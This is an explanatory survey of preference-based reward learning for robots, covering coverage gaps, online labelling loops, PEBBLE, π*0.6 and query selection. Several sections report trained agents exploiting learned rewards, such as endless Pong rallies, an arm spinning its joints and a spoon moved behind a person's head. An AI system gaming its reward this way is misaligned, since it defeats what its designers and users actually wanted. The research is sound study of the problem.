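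A reward model can fit the labels well and still lead to poor choices of action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a linear reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. They showed that its weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the error is measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. They also showed that in some cases, always choosing the action with the highest fitted reward gives an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. In those cases, the data cover the best action well enough for a more cautious method to achieve nearly the same reward as that action.

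Suppose a robot has three grasps, A, B and C. People compare A with B 9,999 times but compare A with C only once. A is the best grasp, and its reward is 1 higher than C's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing A with C picks C with probability 0.27. If that happens, the fitted reward is higher for C than for A, and the robot uses C from then on. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The average error over all 10,000 comparisons is still tiny, because 9,999 of them are between A and B.

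### What comparisons add to the difficulty

Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant, so the error in a single state, which the bound above uses, has no definite value. One has to measure the error in the difference in reward between two trajectories instead. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines coverage this way and finds that comparisons of whole trajectories need better coverage than data with a reward for every step.

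Suppose a robot serves drinks by gripping a jug firmly or loosely, then pouring slowly or fast. In all the labelled recordings, a firm grip goes with fast pouring and a loose grip with slow pouring. Let x be the reward for a firm grip minus the reward for a loose one, and y the reward for slow pouring minus the reward for fast pouring. A comparison of the two kinds of recording depends only on x − y. If people choose each kind equally often, x equals y, but both could be 1 or both could be −1. The robot should grip firmly and pour slowly if both are 1, but grip loosely and pour fast if both are −1.

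Each choice appears in half of the recordings, so the step-by-step coverage ratio for "firm and slow" is only 2. But nobody has judged a recording that contains both choices, so the ratio for the whole trajectory is infinite. Zhan and colleagues prove that even when the true reward is a sum over steps, good coverage of every step doesn't guarantee a good policy, no matter how much data there is.

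Even when the ratio for whole trajectories is finite, it can be very large. In the worst case, it is the single-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps, so a single-step ratio of 2 becomes 1,024 over ten steps. This applies when the reward model could be any function of the trajectory. With a linear model, the labelled pairs only have to differ in the combinations of features that matter to the policy, which is usually far easier to achieve. The drawer example doesn't meet even this requirement, because a and b never differ.

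### Labels from early training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of stopping labelling early. They collected comparisons only at the start of training, fitted the reward model to them, and then trained the policy on that model without new labels. An error-free simulated teacher gave 700 answers for each robot task and about 5,000 for each video game.

The results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the states the agent visited had changed, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Beginners at Pong often miss the ball, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little about how to beat the opponent. Long rallies contain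 few misses, so the reward model could easily have scored them highly.

In a harder test in 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs, each fitted to comparisons collected throughout training, and used them to train new agents from scratch in nine video games. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier because the agent doesn't have to wait for it to improve. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

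The original agents did not exploit the reward model's mistakes for long. When an agent started exploiting a mistake, the exploit soon appeared in its clips, and new labels marked it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, although in some original runs the score dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose.

Missing coverage may not account for all of this. The reward models matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, if the model gives the reward just before an agent picks up an object, the agent could keep returning to that moment. The labels may have covered that moment many times without determining exactly when the reward should arrive. Whether the cause is missing coverage or a mistimed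 reward, the agent repeats something that no labelled clip shows it repeating.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence for robots. The researchers used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They varied the recordings by replacing between none and all of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. A simulated teacher compared every pair among 324 recordings without error, giving 52,326 comparisons. The table shows how well the fitted reward models predicted comparisons among 60 other recordings, and how often policies trained on each reward succeeded.

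| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies earned high returns under the learned reward models, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failures. For reaching, the reward model gave the failing policy a return of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4. The failing policy also scored higher than the one trained on the true reward in the other tasks.

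The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction and kept doing so after the spoon had passed the mouth. As in the drawer example, moving further back and getting closer to the mouth went together in the recordings but not behind the head.

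The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Its joint speeds had no effect on the true reward, but high speeds were slightly correlated with high rewards in the recordings, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The model still predicted comparisons well because such a weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds. With a weight of 0.01, for example, a speed of 5 adds only 0.05 to the reward, but a speed of 500 adds 5 and can outweigh everything else. Training pushed the arm to speeds that the recordings did not contain.

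When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model, the reaching arm did far better. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. A designer who knows which inputs matter can therefore prevent some failures, but choosing the inputs is part of the work that reward learning was meant to avoid.

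The number of comparisons in this experiment overstates how varied the data were. The largest set had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, which had 780, but only eight times as many recordings (324 versus 40). More comparisons of the same recordings mostly make the program's existing estimates more precise. With the extra data, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%.

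Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the labelled recordings, but the policy exploited the penalty as well and performed worse. In a preliminary test, the problem persisted after 50 rounds of adding comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour. The quick repairs in the video games may therefore not work for every task.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

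A reward model can work for the policy trained alongside it and fail for a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using the running robot Half Cheetah. They trained a policy and a reward model together with 2,000 comparisons, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps.

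With more training between rounds, the original policy ran better, but the new policies ran worse. McKinney and colleagues attribute this to which clips were labeled. A policy that trains for longer between rounds gets good early on, so most of its clips show good running and few show how a robot gets from stumbling to running. New policies begin by stumbling, and the reward model gives them poor guidance. This is the opposite of the gap in Pong, where the labels covered the beginner's states but missed the expert's.

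McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is a hypothesis, although they ran the experiment ten times for each setting and trained five new policies on each reward model. In a small grid world, longer training didn't make new policies worse. The simulated teacher made errors because it drew its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, but these errors occurred in every setting.

The errors were easier to locate in a second grid world of 20 by 20 cells, where a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside half from an outside half. The agent got reward for staying inside, and the original policies did so, which left few labels for the outside half. The fitted networks gave high rewards to places in the outside half that deserved none. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

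Averaging five networks removed the failures in this grid world, and every new policy then did at least as well as its original. The networks had false peaks in different places, so averaging lowered them. If five networks make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the largest of a thousand errors falls from about 3.2 to about 1.4. The original policies performed the same with one network as with five, so testing only those would have shown no benefit.

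Averaging helps only where the networks' predictions differ. In the drawer example, five networks fitted with the same penalty on large weights could all settle near 0.5a + 0.5b, and their average would be just as wrong about the jammed drawer. The grid world also suited averaging because each cell had its own input, so there was little basis for the networks' predictions to match on cells missing from the training data.

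Someone who needs only one policy for one robot could keep the original policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that this amounts to learning a policy from preferences, using the reward model only as a training aid. A reusable reward is more useful in robotics, where an owner may replace an arm, change the learning algorithm or want to train a second robot without asking people the same questions again.

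More recent evidence from outside robotics is somewhat more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an imperfect reward function using feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. For glucose monitoring, however, performance fell when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used, which suggests that the corrected reward still contains errors that longer training can exploit. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

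### Telling missing coverage from other faults

A reward model can also be inaccurate because people gave wrong answers or because the model is too simple to represent what they want. These faults have different remedies, so it is worth finding out which one is present.

Collecting more answers about the same behaviour averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't fill gaps in coverage, as the million comparisons of smooth drawers show. Labelling mistakes didn't cause the endless Pong rallies or the failures in the table above, because the simulated teachers in those experiments made none. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that the people in their experiments mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that rate had a minor effect in most games but a severe one in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are rare.

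The two faults can also combine, as with grasp C, where one wrong answer decided the outcome because there was no other answer to correct it. Tien and colleagues found that a teacher who mislabelled fewer than 3% of comparisons could make policies much worse while accuracy on test comparisons stayed high. They measured the difference between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. For the feeding robot, label errors reduced this distance from 0.165 to 0.136 on the labelled recordings, but increased it from 0.130 to 0.164 on the states visited during training. These differences are small and averaged over three runs, but they show why a test on the labelled recordings can miss the damage.

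Learning from ratings can also fail when coverage is good. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) proves that a standard cautious algorithm can fail to find the best policy from ratings, even if the data cover that policy and the ratings rank rewards correctly on average. The algorithm treats each rating as a sample of the true reward, which people's ratings may not be.

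A model that is too simple usually fits the labelled data poorly. Let d be the position of the spoon along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, and let the true reward be −|d|. If every labelled state is in front of the mouth, the linear model r̂ = d fits perfectly, and its error behind the mouth is due to missing coverage. If the labels cover both sides equally, no linear model can fit them. The best one ignores d and gives every answer a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.693. More labels won't lower that loss, but a model that can represent a peak at the mouth will.

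A larger network doesn't always learn a more accurate reward. In one comparison by Tien and colleagues, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled recordings (EPIC distance 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598). The larger network's extra flexibility helped it fit the labelled recordings but also let it make larger errors elsewhere.

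The scratching task is harder to classify. To scratch an itch, the robot has to touch the right place, move the tool a minimum distance and limit its force. The reward model's inputs included every measurement needed to check these conditions, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and no labelling errors. When Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch, performance improved greatly. The labels may well have contained enough information, but the network learned simpler patterns that predicted most of the answers.

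Sometimes the reward model lacks an input that the person used. Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the feeding robot while the labels still depended on it. When trained on the learned reward, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When trained on the true reward, it succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. Labelling more states wouldn't help, because the model's inputs are the same for a full spoon and an empty one.

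An agent can also score poorly because raters wanted something other than a high score. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes gained from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

A policy can perform well even when its reward model has a high loss. In the racing game Enduro, the loss stayed at more than four times its lowest possible value because the simulated teacher distinguished between clips that differed by a single point. The reward model missed these small differences but learned about crashes, and the agent played well. Tien and colleagues found a bad policy trained on a good reward model in Half Cheetah. With the largest set of comparisons, the reward model correctly scored the skilled policy higher than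 the policy trained on that reward model, so the learning algorithm had failed to find good behaviour.

To check whether the labels covered a newly trained policy's behaviour, researchers can show people clips from that policy alongside older ones. If the reward model predicts people's answers well for the old clips but badly for the new ones, the labels didn't cover the new behaviour. If it predicts badly for both, asking some questions twice helps to narrow down the cause. Inconsistent answers suggest a problem with the rater, while consistent ones suggest a problem with the model or its inputs. The check has to use clips from the trained policy, because held-out comparisons from the original recordings can miss the problem. Researchers often use those comparisons because they take no extra work, but they gave the spinning arm's reward model a score of 96.6%.

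## Collecting labels while the policy learns

Clips from a newly trained policy show where the reward model fails, and people's answers about those clips can also repair it. Online labelling does this throughout training, in a loop:

1. The policy controls the robot, and a program records what happens.
2. The program picks segments from the recordings.
3. A person compares or rates them.
4. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
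5. The learning algorithm trains the policy on the new predicted rewards, and the loop starts again.

Each pass adds labels in the states the current policy visits most, so the coverage ratio can fall quickly. In the earlier example, a robot arm touched a glass in 1% of the labelled steps but in half of the steps under its trained policy, a ratio of 50. If people label an equal number of steps from the trained policy, the glass appears in 25.5% of all labelled steps and the ratio falls to about 2. With only a tenth as many new labels, it falls to about 9. One pass is rarely enough, because the policy changes again after the refit.

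### The loop in 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop as three parallel processes, so the simulated robot could keep practising while raters decided on their answers. The first process trained the policy on the predicted rewards and recorded its behaviour. The second took pairs of segments from the recordings and sent them to raters. The third fitted the reward model to the raters' answers and passed the updated model back to the first.

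The policy and the reward model both started as networks with random weights. The first comparisons showed clips from this untrained policy. They made up 175 of the 700 comparisons for the robot tasks and 500 of the 5,500 for each video game. For the games, the reward model trained on the first answers for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the policy began to learn.

The aim was to keep the policy from learning bad, irreversible behaviour from a meaningless reward. Such behaviour can persist because the clips people compare come from the policy itself. If a robot learns to lie still, all its clips show it lying still, so no comparison can favour getting up.

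After the first batch, the query rate fell as training went on. For the robot tasks, the rate after T steps followed

$$\text{rate}(T)\ \propto\ \frac{2\times10^{6}}{T+2\times10^{6}}$$

The labeling rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. The video games used a similar schedule with 5 million in place of 2 million, so about half of the remaining 5,000 comparisons fall in the first quarter of a run. Christiano and colleagues chose a falling rate as a compromise between giving the policy a good reward model from the start and adapting that model as the policy reaches new states. With human raters, they could only approximate the schedule.

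For the games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones as they accumulated. By the end of a run, it had stopped using the oldest 2,500, including all those about the untrained policy. Dropping these labels suits the current policy, which no longer behaves as it did before training. But it could make the reward model less useful for training a new policy, because a new policy starts out untrained.

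### How new comparisons correct the model

The drawer-closing robot's true reward is 2a − b, where a is how far the drawer has moved and b is how hard the robot pushes. The labels on smooth drawers fit any two model weights that add up to 1, and training settled on 0.5 and 0.5. The model therefore gives a reward of 2 to a hard push on a jammed drawer (a = 0, b = 4) and only 1 to a gentle push that works (a = 1, b = 1).

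Training on this model leads the robot to shove at jammed drawers, so clips of jammed drawers appear in the queries. A person who sees one prefers (1, 1) to (0, 4). If the weight on b is w and the weight on a is 1 − w, the model's reward is 1 for (1, 1), for any w, and 4w for (0, 4). The model matches the person's preference only if 4w < 1, so w must be below 0.25.

The penalty on large weights still pulls w towards 0.5, so the fit may stop not far below that limit. Suppose it stops at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The jammed drawer now scores 0.8, and the robot leaves it alone. But a stiff drawer that moves 1 unit under a push of 3 scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, although its true reward is −1. The robot starts forcing stiff drawers, and clips of that reach the rater. If the person prefers (1, 1) to (1, 3), the model needs

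$$(1-w)+3w<1$$

which requires a negative w. The model now treats pushing as a cost.

Weights of 1.2 and −0.2 still give a reward of 1.6 to a drawer that moves 2 units under a push of 4, where the true reward is 0, so the learning isn't finished. If a person preferred (1, 1) to that state, w would fall below −0.5. The reward is overestimated by 6, 2.4 and 1.6 in the three states, so the mistakes that the robot can exploit are getting smaller. Making the same three comparisons at the outset would have had the same effect, but nobody knew then which states the robot would exploit.

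### Overrated and underrated states

In the drawer example, the loop found every mistake because each one made a bad state look good. Training pushes the policy towards states whose predicted reward is too high, so they appear in the clips and people mark them down. But the policy avoids states whose predicted reward is too low, so no clips show them and no labels raise their rewards.

Suppose the robot can close a stiff drawer in three ways, and the reward model is wrong about two of them.

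| Way of closing the drawer | True reward | Reward model at first | Reward model after several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slam it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Push steadily | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lift it slightly and push | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The robot starts by slamming the drawer. People rate this low, so the robot switches to steady pushing, which the reward model scores correctly. From then on, the clips show steady pushing and people's answers match the model's predictions, so nothing in the labels shows that a better method would earn a reward of 3 instead of 1.

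In the regret bound, online labels directly reduce the overestimate of the trained policy's return, but they may not reduce the underestimate of the best policy's return while the two policies behave differently.

Errors were corrected quickly in Ibarz's video game experiments, which supports the claim about overrated states. The experiments did not test the claim about underrated states, which follows from how the loop collects its clips.

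Both claims have exceptions. An overrated state goes uncorrected if the policy never finds it, as happened behind the wall in McKinney's grid world. The estimate for an underrated state can improve without a visit, because labels on other states change the same weights. When the weights for the drawer go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and −0.2, the predicted reward for a light drawer that moves 3 units under a push of 1 rises from 2 to 3.4, closer to its true reward of 5. A flexible network may not extend the correction to the light drawer.

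Randomness in the policy also helps. Suppose the robot chooses each method with probability proportional to e^(r̂/α), where r̂ is the predicted reward and α, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. After the corrections in the table, a robot with a temperature of 1 still lifts the drawer in 9% of its attempts, so a rater should soon see a clip of it doing so. With a temperature of 0.1, it lifts the drawer about twice in a billion attempts.

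### A reward that keeps changing

Every refit of the reward function changes the task the policy is learning. A robot that had nearly mastered slamming has to start again when slamming loses its reward, and if the policy has become too predictable by then, it may not find another behavior. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm that relies on a limit on how far each update can move the policy to keep it exploring. They were concerned that this could provide too little exploration when the reward changes, so they added a bonus for randomness.

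They also chose algorithms that learn from the policy's most recent runs and then discard them. This keeps outdated rewards out of training, but the robot has to produce new experience for every update. Other algorithms need much less new experience because they store each step (the state, action, reward and next state) in a *replay buffer* and train on it many times. In an ordinary task this is safe because the reward for a step never changes.

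Stored rewards go out of date when the learned reward model changes. When the drawer robot first shoved at a jammed drawer, the program stored a reward of 2. After the person's two answers, the model gives that state −0.8, but the buffer still contains the 2, and an algorithm that trains on it keeps learning that shoving is rewarded.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this problem by recalculating the stored rewards. After each refit, the program runs the new reward model over every step in the replay buffer and replaces the old reward. The jammed drawer's reward changes from 2 to −0.8 wherever it appears. This takes some computation but no human time, and each new answer changes what the policy learns from everything the robot has done so far.

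PEBBLE also changes how the loop begins. Instead of showing people an untrained robot's twitching, the program lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a query. During this time, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

Here s^k is the k-th nearest state to s in the replay buffer. A state at a distance of 0.1 from that neighbour gets a reward of −2.3, and one at a distance of 2 gets 0.7. The reward for a region falls as the robot visits it more, so the robot has to keep moving to new regions to get high rewards.

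Lee and colleagues showed 50 steps as a one-second clip, and at that speed 10,000 steps last less than four minutes. A physical robot could run for that long, but if it earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states, it has no reason to avoid hitting the table. The formula also treats all distances alike. An arm can get far from its earlier states by spinning its joints, which gives people varied clips to judge, but those clips may not be relevant to the task.

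With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE did as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm did with the true reward. The researchers also reimplemented Christiano's method with a newer learning algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 comparisons, but it did not do as well as that algorithm did with the true reward.

PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks with a simulated arm, such as opening a door or a drawer. These tasks took far more labels, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the speed of White's novices, a person would need 96 hours to make 50,000 comparisons, though PEBBLE's clips were only 10 steps long.

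To separate the effects of the two ideas, Lee and colleagues used 1,400 comparisons to train a four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs for each version of the method. Recalculating the stored rewards improved the result considerably, and exploring first further improved both learning speed and final performance. Exploring first also helped the reimplemented version of Christiano's method on two of the three tasks, so it is useful outside PEBBLE. PEBBLE gains more from it, though, because it can train the policy on the steps stored during exploration.

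The label counts were much lower when humans gave the answers. A simulated cart learned to swing a pole after 50 comparisons, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg after 200. A hopping robot learned a backflip after 50 comparisons, while Christiano's backflip had taken 900. In both backflip experiments the researchers gave the answers themselves and judged success by watching the robot, so comparing 50 with 900 gives only a rough idea of the saving.

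The two-legged Walker earned the maximum score on the standard hand-written reward while using only one leg. Another 200 human comparisons corrected this fault, and the Walker then walked on both legs.

PEBBLE did worse in later tests. Kharyal and colleagues used it as a baseline for R4 in 2026, and it averaged 246 points out of a possible 1,000 on Walker's walking task. Its five runs varied by more than 200 points. Kharyal's team collected 10 labels per session on this task, while Lee's team had collected 40 to 140. PEBBLE's result therefore seems to depend heavily on its settings, and the 2021 figures are not a safe guide to how many labels a new task needs.

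### When to ask

PEBBLE collects its labels in sessions, so training stops while the person labels, and the person waits while the robot trains. With its largest label budget, it asked for 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps on Walker and Cheetah. White's novices would take 16 minutes to answer 140 queries, while 20,000 steps last less than seven minutes at the speed of the clips. A physical robot would therefore be idle for longer than the person, unless updating the networks took long. Running labeling and training in parallel avoids both waits as long as there are always clips to show, but people then judge clips from an earlier version of the policy.

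The loops also differ in how they spread the labels over training.

| Loop | First labels | Later labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robot tasks | A quarter of the total, on an untrained policy | At a falling rate throughout training |
| Lee and colleagues, Walker and Cheetah | After 10,000 steps of exploration | 40 to 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps until the budget runs out |
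| Kharyal and colleagues, simulated teacher | In closely spaced sessions of 10 or 20 ratings | In sessions further and further apart |

At a fixed rate, PEBBLE uses up its label budget for Walker in ten sessions, or 200,000 steps. Any training after that uses a frozen reward model, and nobody sees the mistakes the policy finds in it. Lowering the rate over time delays this, but leaves few labels for when the policy is good and the remaining differences are small.

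R4's schedule collects labels early to train the reward model on the task before its random starting weights can push the policy toward the wrong behavior. It leaves longer gaps later so that the policy has time to adapt to each new reward model and the next clips show new behavior.

R4 does not depend heavily on this schedule. Kharyal and colleagues found that it could maintain its performance with either the schedule or its rule for picking clips alone, and that using both improved it slightly. The exact schedule therefore seems to matter less than continuing to collect labels, since stopping after the first batch gave poor results in Christiano's experiments.

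These tests scored only the policy that trained alongside the reward model, so they could have missed a drawback of longer gaps between rounds. In McKinney's experiments, longer gaps made the reward model worse for training new policies. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward model should probably keep the early rounds close together, while the robot still performs poorly.

A schedule fixed in advance can't account for events such as the grasping robot's broken thumb joint. If a joint broke late in training under a schedule like R4's, the robot would wait a long time for its next labels.

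### Repeated rounds on physical robots

Daniel's grasping robot was already learning in rounds in 2014, but recent systems start from much more capable policies. In *π*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Before the rounds began, it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the task at hand.

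In each round, the robots attempt the task and people label every attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. A fixed rule turns the labels into rewards by giving −1 for each step and a large additional penalty at the end of a failed attempt, so the robot does best by succeeding quickly.

This loop has no reward model in the sense of the earlier sections. The program instead fits a *value function* V, which predicts the total reward still to come. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. The value function can then judge individual actions, which nobody labelled, by their *advantage* over N steps:

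$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t. Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30.

The program marks each recorded action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and as negative otherwise. It marks all the experts' corrections as positive. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions with these marks as an extra input, much as the policies in Torne's experiments took scores as input. When the policy controls the robot, it always receives the positive mark.

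This should limit reward exploitation because training does not search freely for the highest-scoring actions. The policy would learn an overrated action mainly if a robot or an expert had already performed something like it.

Each round uses all the data collected for the task so far. But Amin and colleagues retrain the policy and value function from their general pretrained versions every time, because they found this helped avoid drift over several rounds. They report the following results for three tasks with two rounds each.

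| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assemble boxes | 600 without and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate passed 90% after one round, and the second round mainly made the robots faster. For boxes, the success rate rose in both rounds, but the number of successes per hour fell after the first round before it doubled.

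The gains were largest on espresso and on a wider range of laundry. Successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved compared with the policy trained on demonstrations. The espresso robot also ran for 13 hours without a break.

The laundry results without corrections are the clearest evidence for the loop, because the robots improved through practice and success labels alone. Amin and colleagues did not compare the loop with a policy that learned from additional demonstrations that took the same human time, so more demonstrations might have worked as well. They did train policies on the same data with two other learning methods, but both did far worse and struggled to improve on the policy the loop had started from. Progress therefore depends on how well the learning method uses the labels, and collecting them over several rounds does not guarantee it.

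People judged every attempt, rather than a small sample of clips as in simulation, but each label covers much more behavior. The robots receive 50 commands a second, so one label on a 200-second attempt covers 10,000 commands, and the value function has to estimate which ones mattered.

Robot time is the larger burden. A box attempt can last up to 600 seconds, so 960 attempts take as much as 160 robot-hours per round. An expert may have to watch the 360 attempts with corrections, which take up to 60 of those hours. People also have to reset the scene after each attempt. Amin and colleagues list the work of resetting, labelling and correcting among the limitations of their method.

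Corrections may also become less useful from round to round. Zhu and colleagues point out that experts may come to trust a policy as it improves and wait longer to step in. An expert who takes the wheel just before a vehicle hits a tree teaches the policy to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path. In their simulated tasks, policies learned less from late corrections than from prompt ones. A loop that marks every correction as positive doesn't distinguish between the two.

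The robots also explore little. Amin and colleagues describe the exploration as largely greedy, and rely on randomness in the policy and on the experts' corrections to find new solutions. That works when the first policy already behaves reasonably, but it doesn't solve the problem of underrated states. A robot with a slow but working way to fold sleeves may never try a faster one unless an expert happens to use it while correcting something else.

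## Choosing which behaviour to ask about

Each pass of the labelling loop needs a rule for picking the segments that people judge. If a program picks pairs at random, many of the queries will have answers it could already predict, such as whether a person prefers a robot walking to one lying on its back. With *active query selection*, the program scores many possible queries by how informative their answers are likely to be and sends people only the highest-scoring ones.

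The grasping robot asked for a rating only when its Gaussian process's uncertainty was high enough. For comparisons, the usual methods start from several candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. Each candidate gives a probability for each possible answer to a query, and the methods differ in how they turn those probabilities into a score for the query.

### Disagreement between reward models

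Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models. They trained each model on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. Models trained this way tend to predict similar rewards for a behaviour when the comparisons are enough to determine its reward, and different rewards when they are not.

The program drew ten times as many pairs of segments as people would judge. Each network predicted the preference for each pair, and people received the pairs with the highest variance between predictions:

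$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(P_m-\bar P\big)^2$$

P_m is network m's probability that the person prefers the first segment, and P̄ is the average over the M networks. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107. If all three networks predict 0.5, they all rate the two segments as about equally good, so the variance is zero.

Three networks are a small sample of all the reward functions that could fit the answers. All three may also make the same mistake, as they could with the jammed drawer, and the variance would not reveal the error.

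### Removing volume

Sadigh and colleagues had only a few weights to learn in 2017, so their program could work with a whole probability distribution over weight vectors w. When a person answers a question, the program multiplies the probability of each w by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the *volume* that the answer removes. Sadigh's method picks the question whose less useful answer removes the most:

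$$\max_{\text{question}}\ \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(1\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(2\mid w)]\big\}$$

If the average probability of answer 1 is p, then answer 1 removes 1 − p and answer 2 removes p. The smaller of these is largest, at one half, when p is one half. The method therefore searches for questions that split the candidates evenly.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a question can divide the possible preferences evenly and still be too hard for a person to answer. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference.

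For example, a program might have 100 equally probable candidates and two questions to choose from. On the easy question, 50 candidates predict answer 1 with certainty and the other 50 predict answer 2 with certainty. Either answer rules out 50 candidates, which removes a volume of one half. On the coin-flip question, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer halves every candidate's probability, which also removes a volume of one half. But the program learns nothing from the coin-flip question, because rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 returns each candidate to its original probability.

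Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question scores higher under volume removal than one that shows the same clip twice, even though a person can only guess at the answer. They point out that the method had worked well in practice only because the best question is hard to find. The search usually stops at another high-scoring question, which may be informative.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about w, in bits. It equals the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights:

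$$I=H(\bar P)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P_w)\big],\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here P_w is the probability of answer 1 for a person with weights w, and P̄ is its average over all candidates. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is high when people would find the question hard to answer, whatever their preferences.

The easy question gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information, and the coin-flip question 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The table adds two questions between them, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for differences in return of 1 and 5. In each row, half the candidates assign answer 1 the first probability listed, and half assign it the second.

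| Question | Candidates' predictions | Volume removed | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Small difference | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.16 bits |
| Large difference | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.94 bits |
| Certain answer | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |

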